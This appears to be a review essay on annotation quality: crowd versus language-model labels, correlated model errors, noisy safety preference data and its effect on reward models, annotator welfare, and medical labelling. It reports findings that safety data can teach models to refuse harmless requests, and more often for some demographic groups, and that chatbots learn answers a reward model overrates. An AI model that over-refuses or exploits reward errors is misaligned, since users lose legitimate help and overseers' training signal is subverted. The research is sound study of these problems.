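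A requester can spend the savings on an expert to get better labels. Suppose three annotators label every item in the job with unclear instructions, and an expert who is always right decides whenever they disagree. The expert would see 51% of the items, and accuracy would rise from 76% to 92.5%. About nine in ten of the remaining errors would be on unclear items where all three annotators made the same mistake, so the expert should also check some unanimous labels. The expert needs clear rules too, just as the annotation companies' checkers did.

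### Using language models to find errors

A language model can relabel every item very cheaply, and people can then review the items where its label differs from the original. Nahum and colleagues tested this on deciding whether a text is consistent with its source. They took 160 items from each of four existing datasets and combined the answers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, asking each model four versions of the question. Two of the researchers acted as experts and judged the disputed items without seeing either label.

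One item was about a 15-year-old who had driven a tractor as a taxi for drunk friends. A computer-written summary said he was driving a taxi, and its label in the dataset was "consistent". The models classified it as inconsistent, and the experts agreed.

| Dataset | Models' label differed from the original | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
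| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The original label was wrong in slightly under half of the disputes, so automatically replacing every disputed label would have done more harm than good. The models' confidence helped to narrow the search for errors, since more than two-thirds of the labels were wrong when the models gave a different answer a probability above 95%.

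These error rates are minimums for the items tested, because the experts didn't check items on which the models and the original annotators agreed. The experts' own judgments are also open to question. Working separately, they agreed on 76% of the items they reviewed, and discussion raised that to 93%.

The researchers also compared the models with a new crowd. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and asked them to explain each answer. After reading the explanations, the researchers rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%). Many explanations were meaningless, were copied from the text, or contradicted the worker's own label. Even among the 1,200 accepted answers, agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was only 0.07, compared with 0.71 between GPT-4's answers to the four versions of the question.

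The comparison favours GPT-4, since one model's labels should agree with each other more than three strangers' labels do. But the models also matched the experts' labels much better than the crowd did. The experiment is good evidence against hiring lightly screened, untrained workers for a task that requires close reading. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how trained workers would have done.

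The errors affected both training and testing. Reversing or removing training labels that conflicted with the models' confident predictions improved a smaller model trained on the data by up to 4%. Doing the same to random labels didn't help. On the corrected test items, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the faulty labels, fell from second to eighth among nine models, probably because it had learned to reproduce the original mistakes.

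*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports even more errors in two datasets for translating English sentences into formal logic. Human reviewers found mistakes in about 42% of the items they examined, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. The paper also introduces a way to use language models to choose which items people should review first. This is a sensible division of work because the model only has to flag possible mistakes, which a person then checks.

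### Models, careful readers and crowd workers

If a model can find human errors, a requester might ask whether people need to do the labelling at all. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared 13 models with two groups of people on yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. They drew 100 texts from each study. The three researchers, doctoral students at Harvard, labelled all the texts themselves. They didn't practise together or discuss difficult cases, so that they would have only the written instructions the models had.

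The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and split the studies into two groups of seven by how much the students agreed with each other. In the group with higher agreement, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest and one of the smallest, had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other group, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Most models therefore agreed with a student about as well as another student did, and sometimes better.

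The 165 crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did in both groups of studies. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least.

Students, models and crowd workers tended to disagree about the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a third student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% of the time when they differed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and instructions rather than the faults of one kind of annotator.

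They also tested this by rewriting the instructions for one study, on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This probably overstates the benefit of the new instructions, because the students relabelled the same items under rules they had written themselves. But most of the recent models, which hadn't helped write the rules, also agreed more with the students. Two of the smallest models did worse, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly.

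The results of Nakamura and colleagues indicate that, on short political texts with written rules, a good model agrees with an attentive untrained reader about as well as another such reader does, and better than a typical crowd worker does. They don't support the paper's broader claim that there is now little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality alone. The study had no reference labels for most texts, so it measured agreement, not accuracy. A trained team that discussed difficult cases would also probably have done better than three people working alone, as the researchers acknowledge.

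### Ten models are not ten opinions

Models share errors too, so having several of them vote may not correct one model's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three collections of short texts. The reference label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people.

To measure how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

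effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If errors are independent, r is 0 and nine voters count as nine. If everyone always errs together, r is 1 and they count as one. On the main collection r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. For comparison, r is about 0.19 in the job with unclear instructions, which makes its seven annotators worth about 3.3 votes.

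All nine models were wrong, meaning they differed from the label most people chose, on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors should have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the items are ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

On the main collection, Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a plain majority vote (70.7% versus 72.0%) because it treated shared errors as evidence of reliability. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

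Other studies have found the same pattern with larger panels. Ten models were worth about 3.5 votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 32 were worth only about two in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026). A panel can still be useful. The 21 model set-ups in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, were worth about 2.6 votes but together did better than any one of them. In Kohli's tests, the best single model generally matched or beat the panel, but a requester would need reference labels to identify that model.

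People's errors also overlap, but apparently less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for the same items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate is rough because it used only the number of people who chose each answer, and so had to treat annotators as interchangeable.

Models also make mistakes that most people don't. Kohli's nine models labelled too many pairs of texts as contradictions. These errors made up about half of the cases in which all nine were wrong, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions. People can catch such errors if they read the items independently, which is a good reason to combine human and model labels. In *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, even with a good model, the aggregated labels were less accurate with a few crowd workers than with a larger crowd.

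The combination is much less useful if the workers secretly use a chatbot, because a similar model will find few errors in their labels. Experts therefore need to check a random sample of the labels that no model has flagged, as they did for ImageNet.

### Correcting the total instead of the labels

A requester who needs only an overall figure, such as the share of unsafe messages on a website, can correct it without finding the individual mistakes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that does this by combining a large set of model labels with a small set of reference labels.

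A simple version works for worker A from the earlier example. A marked 24% of messages unsafe. If a random sample with reference labels shows that A catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the true share is

(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

The total is now right, although A's 120 wrong labels are still in the file.

This assumes that every message has a correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range if some don't. Suppose 180 of 1,000 messages are clearly unsafe, 720 are clearly safe and the rules don't settle the other 100. The share of unsafe messages is then between 18% and 28%, depending on how the requester decides the unsettled cases. Instead of reading every message, people can judge a random sample for ambiguity and use disagreement between models to estimate ambiguity in the rest. Calling too many messages ambiguous is safer than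 calling too few, because the range is then wider than necessary instead of misleadingly narrow.

A range doesn't help a requester who wants to train a filter. The requester still has to write a rule for the 100 unsettled messages, leave them out, or train on the divided votes.

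## How reliable are the labels that teach language models what is harmful?

Developers teach language models about harm with preference labels and with labels that mark a single message or answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators sometimes make mistakes with both kinds, but the errors reach the finished model in different ways.

### How a wrong label reaches the model

Developers often use safe-or-unsafe labels to train a filter that checks what users type and what the chatbot answers. Errors in these labels change what the filter lets through, but not the chatbot itself. Developers also test models against the labels, so a wrong label can make a dangerous model look safe.

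Preference labels change a chatbot's answers, either through a reward model or directly. The direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Scattered errors weaken what the model learns from preferences but rarely reverse it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a simple formula for this. If careful people would prefer answer A with probability p, and random mistakes flip a share n of the labels, then the share of labels favouring A is

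(1 − n) × p + n × (1 − p).

Suppose 95% of careful annotators would prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 77% favour the refusal, and the gap between the two reward scores shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.2. The refusal still scores higher, but the recipe could now overtake it with a smaller advantage in length or politeness. A mistake that most annotators share can also put the recipe ahead, whereas random flips would have to affect more than half of the labels to do so.

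*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the next stage of training amplifies a reward model's errors, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates.

### The early agreement figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between two summaries. The researchers agreed with each other about as often (73%), and chance agreement would be about 50%. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but leaving out workers with lower agreement rates didn't help.

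*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports similar figures from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI screened its annotators, trained them and answered their questions in a chat room, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may have improved the judgments, but it wasn't necessary for high agreement.

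We can also learn little about harm from the InstructGPT figure, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training labels when a user asked for something potentially harmful. It asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Anthropic collected preferences about harm more directly for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by having crowd workers try to provoke a model into harmful answers and then pick the more harmful of two answers. It selected workers mainly for how sophisticated their conversations were, not for how accurate their labels were. Across the project, the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

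That 63% agreement is hard to convert into an error rate. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. If some pairs had no better answer, neither figure is a good measure of accuracy.

Annotators probably disagreed partly because of the question they were asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. When they had to give one overall preference, they agreed on 61.7%. To choose between a useful but risky answer and a safe but useless one, workers must decide how much each quality counts, and they decide differently. Training on the overall preferences also improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgments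 did.

### Harmful answers that won the comparison

A preference label can be correct and still give the model a bad example to follow. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which developers had used to train more than 200 models. They took a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations in which crowd workers had chosen the less harmful answer, and sorted the chosen answers into three groups:

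- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model repeated the question, misunderstood it or produced nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the other answer was worse.

The auditors labelled the answers themselves, and other readers would no doubt label some of them differently. But most of the chosen answers would count as good only if those readers disagreed with the auditors a great deal.

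The crowd workers may have chosen carefully and still produced these figures. If both answers explain how to steal a car, the vaguer one is the correct choice. A reward model can learn something useful from that choice, since it learns only that one answer is better than the other. But also training the chatbot to imitate the preferred answers is a problem, because it teaches the chatbot to write the vaguer instructions for stealing a car. Developers commonly do this before DPO, and Chehbouni and colleagues did it in their own experiments.

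If annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, developers could leave out preferred answers that are harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023), a later dataset labelled by 70 crowd workers, includes both preference and safety labels.

Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to encourage variety, and the workers understood it in very different ways. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset contains no severity ratings, so a training program gives all these questions equal weight.

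Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models on the data, chosen because they had little earlier safety training. They concluded that the dataset can teach models to refuse harmless requests, and to refuse more for some demographic groups than for others. One likely reason is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the part of the data about harm than in the part about helpfulness, so a model could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of harm.

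### Newer labels, checked by people and models

In more recent projects, language models often produce the safety labels and people check a sample. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used models to create 51,000 requests and answers in 13 language settings. Each item is paired with a rule that a model extracted from an AI law, draft law or official guideline. Five models judged whether the item broke its rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed.

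They then drew 1,040 items, 20 of each type in each language setting, and showed each item with its rule to ten people on Prolific who spoke the language as their first or main one. The table gives the share of individual judgments that matched the models' label.

| Type of item | Match with the models' label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests in professional or official-sounding language | 82.8% |
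| Requests with added text meant to fool a filter | 82.8% |
| A model's answers | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

The answers were deliberately difficult. The safe ones seem to go along with a bad request before steering away from it, rather than openly refusing, so people would probably agree more about ordinary chatbot answers. But the researchers had already discarded every item on which the models were badly split, which probably raised all the figures.

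The majority vote of the ten judgments on each answer matched the models' label for 215 of the 260 answers (82.7%). If each person had the same 72.6% chance of matching on every answer, independently of the others, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that people tended to disagree with the models on some of the same answers. Either the models or most of the people misread the rule in those cases, and agreement figures can't show which.

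This uncertainty also affects tests of filters. The best filter that Zhao and colleagues tested caught 99% of the unsafe simple requests but only 49% of the unsafe answers. Some of what it missed may have been wrongly labelled as unsafe.

Models don't always agree with each other either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models from two families judge the *BeaverTails* answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. The dataset came without detailed labelling guidelines, so each model had to apply its own standard of what is unsafe.

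Oesterling and colleagues also infer that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the *BeaverTails* labels. They relied on earlier findings that people disagree about safety more than models do, and didn't ask anyone to relabel the data. The inference is plausible, but it applies results from one category of harm to the whole dataset, and some of the five models were small.

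*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared safety labels from GPT-4o with labels from people. GPT-4o sorted 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators, working from detailed guidelines with examples, labelled 3,000 of the same answers. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.64 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.67 among the annotators on a subset that more than one of them labelled.

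Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised the model's kappa to 0.67. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this as a sign that many disagreements were borderline cases, but such a small rise is weak evidence.

Individual crowd workers can be much less consistent. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated how well chatbot answers supported users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the workers' average score at an alpha of 0.58, while a typical worker agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. Because there were no reference labels, this is better evidence that one worker's rating is noisy than that the model is right. However, when the researchers looked at the disputed cases, they tended to agree with the model.

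### How much of the disagreement is error?

Researchers who study noisy preferences often count disagreement as error. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) say that 20% to 40% of the preferences in typical training data are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise. These figures make sense only if every pair of responses has a right answer, and many pairs may not have one.

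The DICES dataset allows a closer look because so many people labelled the same items. In the version that Oesterling and colleagues analysed, 123 annotators each rated 350 conversations between users and a chatbot, for a total of 43,050 ratings. Safety experts supplied reference labels. The users often said something hostile or false on purpose, but the annotators had to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe.

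Oesterling and colleagues fitted a short set of rules to each annotator's labels, and another set to the experts' labels. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Comparing the two sets showed where an annotator's idea of safety departed from the experts', and three differences stood out:

- Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had said, although the chatbot's reply was harmless.
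- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Judging the user's message is clearly an error, and a clearer page might prevent it. The other two are less clearly mistakes. The experts considered such replies safe, but the annotators' instructions were unclear on this, and one could reasonably argue that a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly about a racist remark.

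The analysis identifies kinds of disagreement but doesn't measure how common each one is. The best available estimate comes from the two preference datasets mentioned earlier, in which error alone explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. If harm labels are similar, much of what researchers call noise comes from close calls, gaps in the instructions and differences in values, which more careful annotators would not remove.

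### Judgments of harm depend on who is judging

Some of these differences are related to annotators' backgrounds. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice. The chatbot spoke kindly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to consider it safe. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education labelled that unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

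With only 350 conversations, a rule that separates two groups may depend on very few examples. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using these patterns to predict what an individual will think, and do not claim that age or education causes the difference.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites other studies with similar findings. In research by Patton and colleagues on tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, student annotators consistently saw less aggression than community members did. Another study in the review found that people were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

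A majority vote can hide such differences. Within most demographic groups in DICES, a majority considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. A filter trained on the overall vote would learn to treat those conversations as safe. *BeaverTails* acknowledges that its 70 crowd workers weren't very diverse, so some disagreements of this kind may be missing from that dataset.

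### One written policy, or every annotator's view?

Some researchers would handle disagreement by writing a more precise policy and having everyone apply it. This is practical because a filter has to either block a message or let it through, and a written rule lets the requester identify and correct wrong labels and explain to people why their messages were blocked. The 88% match on simple requests in *BabelSafe* suggests that untrained people can apply a specific rule fairly consistently, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test a group without the rules.

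Munir and colleagues argue that crowd workers agree partly because they fear losing pay, so their agreement may reflect obedience more than shared judgment. They want requesters to treat disagreement as information and record the range of views instead of looking for one right answer.

Writing a clearer rule also means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues cite the principle that a chatbot should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who turns this into a usable instruction has to decide whose idea of equality counts. If the rule stays vague, whichever annotators are in the majority that day make that decision, and outsiders can't read or challenge it.

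The strongest reason to keep individual views is that some annotators know more than others. Members of a community know its slang and the people involved, so they may recognise a threat that students miss. In such cases their labels are evidence of what the message means, and outvoting them makes the data less accurate. A written policy can't supply that knowledge, though the requester can use one to decide whom to hire.

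But some dissenting labels are mistakes. Some of the DICES annotators had judged the wrong part of the conversation, and a dataset that keeps every vote as a legitimate perspective will include their errors too. Requesters still have to separate errors from opinions, which is difficult without asking annotators for their reasons.

Developers who keep these views still have to decide how to use them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each underrepresented group's extra rules to the majority's, so that a filter would flag whatever any of these groups considers harmful. Adding rules this way can only make a filter stricter. If five groups each wanted to block a different 4% of otherwise acceptable answers, the filter would block 20% of them. The uneven refusals in Chehbouni and colleagues' experiments suggest that over-blocking can hurt the groups the extra rules are meant to protect.

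Requesters can do much of what both sides want. They can write a specific rule, keep every answer along with the reason for it, and look for groups that consistently read the rule differently. When the dispute is about what a message means, they should ask people who know its context. When it is about what a chatbot ought to do, somebody has to decide and publish the decision. Training on an undisclosed majority vote is the worst option because it discards the disagreement without resolving it.

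### Adding wrong labels on purpose

To find out how much label errors matter, researchers flip a known share of preference labels and train on the result. Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model and treated its preferences as the truth, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They then used DPO to train a smaller model on labels with error rates from 5% to 50%. They measured its win rate, the share of test requests on which its answer beat that of the same model before preference training.

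Raising the label error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was at most about 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did slight harm when half were. If real datasets have error rates of 20% to 40%, as is usually estimated, the noisiest are close to the point where the win rate falls steeply.

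Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged that pick against the original model's default answer. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports a comparable experiment with DPO on Anthropic's data. The table shows the win rates with ordinary training.

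| What the researchers tested | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B (Wang and colleagues) | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B (Wang and colleagues) | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Final model, Llama-3.2-3B (Wang and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Final model, Qwen-3-1.7B (Wang and colleagues) | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
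| Final model (*On Symmetric Losses*) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

The losses range from five to twenty points, so they evidently depend on the model and the test as well as the labels. The 43.9% is below half, which means that letting that reward model choose among 20 answers was worse than not choosing at all.

The labels in the first column already contained human errors, and a random flip can turn a wrong label into a right one. If 30% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of them at random would make 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% wrong, and flipping 40% would make 46% wrong. These experiments therefore compare models trained on labels with some errors to models trained on labels with more, and can't show how good the models would be with no label errors.

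Wrong labels also distort the tests used to evaluate models. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a model trained with DPO matched the preferences in Anthropic's test data 63.6% of the time, and 55.2% after the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels. Errors in the test labels may account for much of the gap between the 63.6% figure and a perfect score.

Most of this evidence concerns helpfulness or summaries, and the results on safety are more mixed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 75.7%. On the test's safety questions, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% unless all the labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences are clearer, so a model can learn them from noisier labels. That is plausible for a request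 for help building a bomb, but much less so for the borderline answers in *BabelSafe*.

*CleanRM* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of label noise on a chatbot's safety. It compares chatbots whose reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, with and without methods that correct for label noise. Without correction, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on the HarmBench test and 0.287 on the FFT test. One existing correction method raised these scores to 0.705 and 0.401, and the paper's own method raised the FFT score to about 0.52. The corrections may have helped for reasons other than removing errors, but the results are good evidence that label noise in safety data makes chatbots less safe.

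Wang and colleagues' correction gives almost no weight to pairs where the model's prediction most strongly contradicts the label, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong. Ordinary training adjusts the model most on those pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped in a dataset of summaries, the correction raised the Llama reward model's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the labels for any kind of item are wrong. Gao and colleagues tried three patterns of error and found that each did similar damage, but none imitated a misreading shared by most annotators. If most annotators shared a misreading, the correction would tend to ignore the few correct labels, much as Dawid–Skene gives them less weight.

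### What workers know before they read harmful text

People who label harmful content have to read or watch it, and requesters differ widely in what they tell these workers beforehand. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 requesters, 16 from industry and seven from universities, who had posted tasks involving material such as hate speech, harassment or violence. The researchers recruited them through social media, publications and referrals, so requesters who care about the subject may be overrepresented.

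Some requesters gave explicit warnings, and one told workers that the task could cause fear and depression. Others mentioned only that the material "might be sensitive or controversial", or added keywords such as "toxicity" to the task listing. One thought that an honest description of the task made a separate warning unnecessary. Requesters based their decisions largely on their own guesses about what workers could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet users had already seen similar material, while another went through the material with colleagues to agree on a limit.

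Several requesters learned from complaints that the work had harmed workers. One worker told a requester that the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another requester got emails from workers who hadn't felt prepared and wanted a warning next time. But complaints are an unreliable signal. One requester had stopped asking for feedback because he or she believed that workers exaggerate, and another pointed out that the platform's feedback form never reached people who left early. One requester told workers they could stop at any time but didn't pay those who did.

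One requester said their company would impose no consequences for failing to inform workers. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Many of the requesters saw a conflict between warning workers and getting good data. Some worried a warning would put people off or influence their answers. One chose not to use Prolific's filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the project needed people who would react to the material. Others thought warnings improved the data, and one had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. These are impressions from interviews, and Qian and colleagues didn't test whether warnings change the labels.

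Leaving out the warning could bias the labels too. If the annotators most upset by hate speech quit halfway, those who remain may be more tolerant of it and label more of it "safe". Because judgments vary so much with background, the people who leave may also be the ones who best understand the insults.

A requester can warn workers about what they may have to read without hinting at how to label any particular message. For example, the requester could write: "Some of these messages contain racist abuse or descriptions of violence. You can stop at any point, and we will pay you for what you have done." A requester who still worries about the warning's influence could show it to a random half of the workers and compare the two groups' labels and dropout rates.

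## How reliable are crowd labels in medicine and driving?

Labels for medical scans and street scenes can be nearly all correct and still be dangerous, because the rare cases matter most. These cases are often hard to label too, such as a very small tumour or a child half hidden by a van.

A missing label can be worse than a wrong one. If an annotator labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, a car trained on the picture still learns that there is a person to brake for, but if the annotator draws no box, the training program treats the cyclist as background. Missing labels are also harder to find, because a checker can spot a wrong class by looking at the finished boxes but has to search the whole picture for someone who has no box.

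The specialists who could prevent such mistakes have little time for labelling. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites a project that took six months to get expert labels for 340 sentences from radiology reports. A crowd labelled 717 sentences in under two days for less than $600, and software trained on the crowd's labels did better than software trained on the experts' labels because it had more examples.

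### Judging fatty livers from ten facts

Untrained people can't diagnose a disease, but they might be able to say which of two patients a third one resembles. Rother, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, tested this idea on fatty liver disease. In place of crowd workers, they used 29 students, mostly of computer science, in a supervised laboratory.

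Each student saw 30 sets of three patient records. In each set, one patient had a fatty liver and one didn't, and the student decided which of the two the third patient was more like. The records gave ten facts, including age, alcohol consumption, diabetes and blood test results. The reference labels came from MRI scans that measured the fat in each liver, and the researchers left out mild cases.

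The students gave 437 right answers out of 870, or 50.2%, about what guessing would give. A majority vote would have been right on 15 of the 30 sets. On ten sets, at least three-quarters of the students chose the same wrong answer, and on four of those all 29 did. Students were right 52% of the time when they felt certain and 47% when they felt uncertain, a difference that could be chance.

Three experts from medicine, epidemiology and data visualisation did about as well as the students. The study didn't test liver specialists, and the physician among the three didn't know which disease it was about.

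For many of these patients, the ten facts may not contain the answer. Rother and colleagues acknowledge that the task would challenge even a medical expert. They wrote a simple program that used all ten facts to choose the more similar record. It got 18 of the 30 sets right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 18% of the time. But the program was right on all eight sets where it found one record clearly closer, including two that every student got wrong. The students probably gave some facts too much weight. More votes wouldn't have corrected that, and without the MRI scans nobody would have known that so many unanimous answers were wrong.

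### Marking features of skin lesions

A crowd did much better when the answer was visible in the image. Dermatologists examine moles through a lighted magnifier and look for structures such as dots, lines and a mesh-like network of pigment. Kentley and colleagues asked users of DiagnosUs, an app that turns medical labelling into a competition, whether each of six such structures was present in 248 images, and collected 139,731 answers.

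Seven dermatologists did the same task in the app, and the researchers used the labels from the first five to finish each feature. The majority vote of those five was the reference label. The table gives the median kappa for each kind of comparison.

| Feature | Two experts | Two crowd members | Crowd member and expert vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules (larger dots) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
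| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Pigment network | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regression (scar-like or speckled areas) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blood vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The crowd came closest to the experts on pigment networks and regression. The last column doesn't show that the crowd outperformed individual experts, because a vote of five cancels some of each expert's mistakes and is easier to agree with than one person. A fairer test would also compare each expert with a vote of the others.

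The exception was blood vessels, on which crowd members agreed with each other more than with the experts, which suggests a shared misunderstanding. The app's tutorial had left out several kinds of vessel, so the crowd may have consistently overlooked them.

Many of the users also had medical training. Of the 190 who gave their occupation, 114 (60%) were doctors, medical students, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and two were dermatologists. The researchers dropped the answers of anyone who scored below 83% on images with a clear expert verdict. At least one of the researchers worked for Centaur Labs, the company that runs the app. The results are good evidence that a screened crowd with some medical knowledge can recognise these features in well-chosen pictures, but they do not show whether it could tell a melanoma from a mole.

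Crowds have also done well on some other visual tasks. Kentley and colleagues cite a study in which South Korean students learned to recognise malaria-infected blood cells about as accurately as experts after three hours of training. In another, a crowd outlined abdominal organs in CT scans about as well as a radiologist did. Crowds did much worse on the airway measurements described earlier, which also came from CT scans.

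### Experts' agreement as a ceiling

Requesters can't expect a crowd to reliably match a label that experts can't agree on. Kentley and colleagues first asked 20 specialists to look for 31 finer features, and agreement was poor to moderate on all but seven. They merged the 31 into nine broader features, then dropped three because the experts still agreed too little and there were too few examples. The crowd therefore got its good results on questions chosen partly because experts could answer them consistently.

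Experts can agree closely on one type of tissue and much less on another, even within one set of images. López-Pérez, Amgad and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes*, used images of breast cancer tissue in which two senior pathologists had outlined regions. The pathologists' outlines had a Dice score of 0.87 for tumour, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.52 for areas of immune cells. An annotator's score of 0.5 against one of these pathologists would therefore be poor for tumour but about as good as the other pathologist's for immune cells.

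Experts agreed much more closely on eye scans. In *Biomedical Data Annotation* (Anderson, Sadiq and colleagues, 2023), two senior eye doctors and three trainees marked pockets of fluid in ten scans from people with diabetes. The two seniors agreed with a kappa of 0.94, while the lowest kappa between a senior and a trainee was 0.56. One of the seniors then went through the trainees' mistakes with them, but average agreement fell slightly in the next round, from 0.71 to 0.68.

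The reference labels in that study combined the two seniors' own outlines, so the seniors were bound to score well against them. Even so, the trainees did much worse towards the edge of the scan than near the centre. The area shared by a trainee's outline and the reference averaged 62% of the total area the two covered near the centre, and 28% towards the edge. The seniors' figures were 89% and 83%.

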